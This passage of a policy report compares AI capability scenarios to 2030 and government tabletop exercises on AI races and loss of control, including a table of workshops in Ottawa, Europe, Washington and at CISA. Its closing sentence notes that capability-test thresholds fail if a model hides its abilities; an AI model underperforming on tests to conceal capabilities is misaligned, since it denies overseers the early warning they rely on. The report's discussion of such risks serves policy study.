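The OECD's four scenarios cover only how capable AI could be by 2030 if progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) score nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. If progress continues at its recent pace, problem solving rises from 2 to 4 and robotic intelligence from 2 to 3. If it accelerates, problem solving reaches 5 and robotic intelligence 4. The experts they interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or continue at its recent pace, but all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

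A small change in assumptions can make these futures very different. The length of software tasks that AI could complete successfully 50 per cent of the time had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would double eight times in 56 months, growing 256-fold. In the accelerating scenario, each doubling happens 10 per cent faster than the last. If that means each takes 10 per cent less time, the length would double about 15 times in the same 56 months, growing about 40,000-fold. The formula gives an infinite length after 70 months, so it can't hold for long.

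Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025, some of which was soon outdated. They report that AI could solve 20 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By September 2026 models had reached 94 per cent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

The trajectories describe what AI could do but not how developers or governments would behave, so a ministry that wanted to study a race would have to add the competitors' decisions itself.

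### How the exercises compare

| | Who took part | Loss of control | Race | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ottawa workshop** | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | Included | Assumed | Recommendations; no visible effect on Canada's AI strategy |
| **European exercises** | 15–20 senior officials in each of three countries | Not the focus, which was criminal misuse | A rival model appears | List of priorities |
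| **US Capitol forum** | About 80 people, including two members of Congress | Discussed | Questioned | List of policy options |
| **Institute for Security and Technology** | Players in the roles of US agencies and others | Possible incident | China may have AGI | Practice in handling a crisis |
| **CISA exercise** | More than 50 government and industry experts | Not the focus, which was current cyber threats | Not the focus | Playbook |

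The Government Office for Science's Take-Off includes both a race and a loss of control, but it is a story rather than a game with opposing players. The sessions in Ottawa and Europe had no opposing players either. The Ottawa participants discussed races already written into the scenarios, and the European players all acted as one government's cabinet. Such exercises can help a government prepare for a rival's move, but they can't show whether the rival would have held back in return for a credible promise. A rival would do so in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Teams in Intelligence Rising do act for both countries, but most of the players are Western. Learning much more would require officials from the actual rivals to play together, and they might not want to reveal how they would behave.

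CISA's exercise led to the most definite result, perhaps because it dealt with a narrow problem and CISA was already responsible for responding to cyber incidents. In most governments, no agency is obviously responsible for loss of control, which would explain why participants in both Ottawa and Washington proposed new offices to deal with it.

Lack of concern doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least in the United States. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 American national security practitioners. Most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable, but they disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered. That is a problem for the thresholds the European officials wanted, because a government that waits for visible damage might respond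 too late. A threshold based on what a model can do in tests could give an earlier warning, provided the model doesn't hide its abilities.
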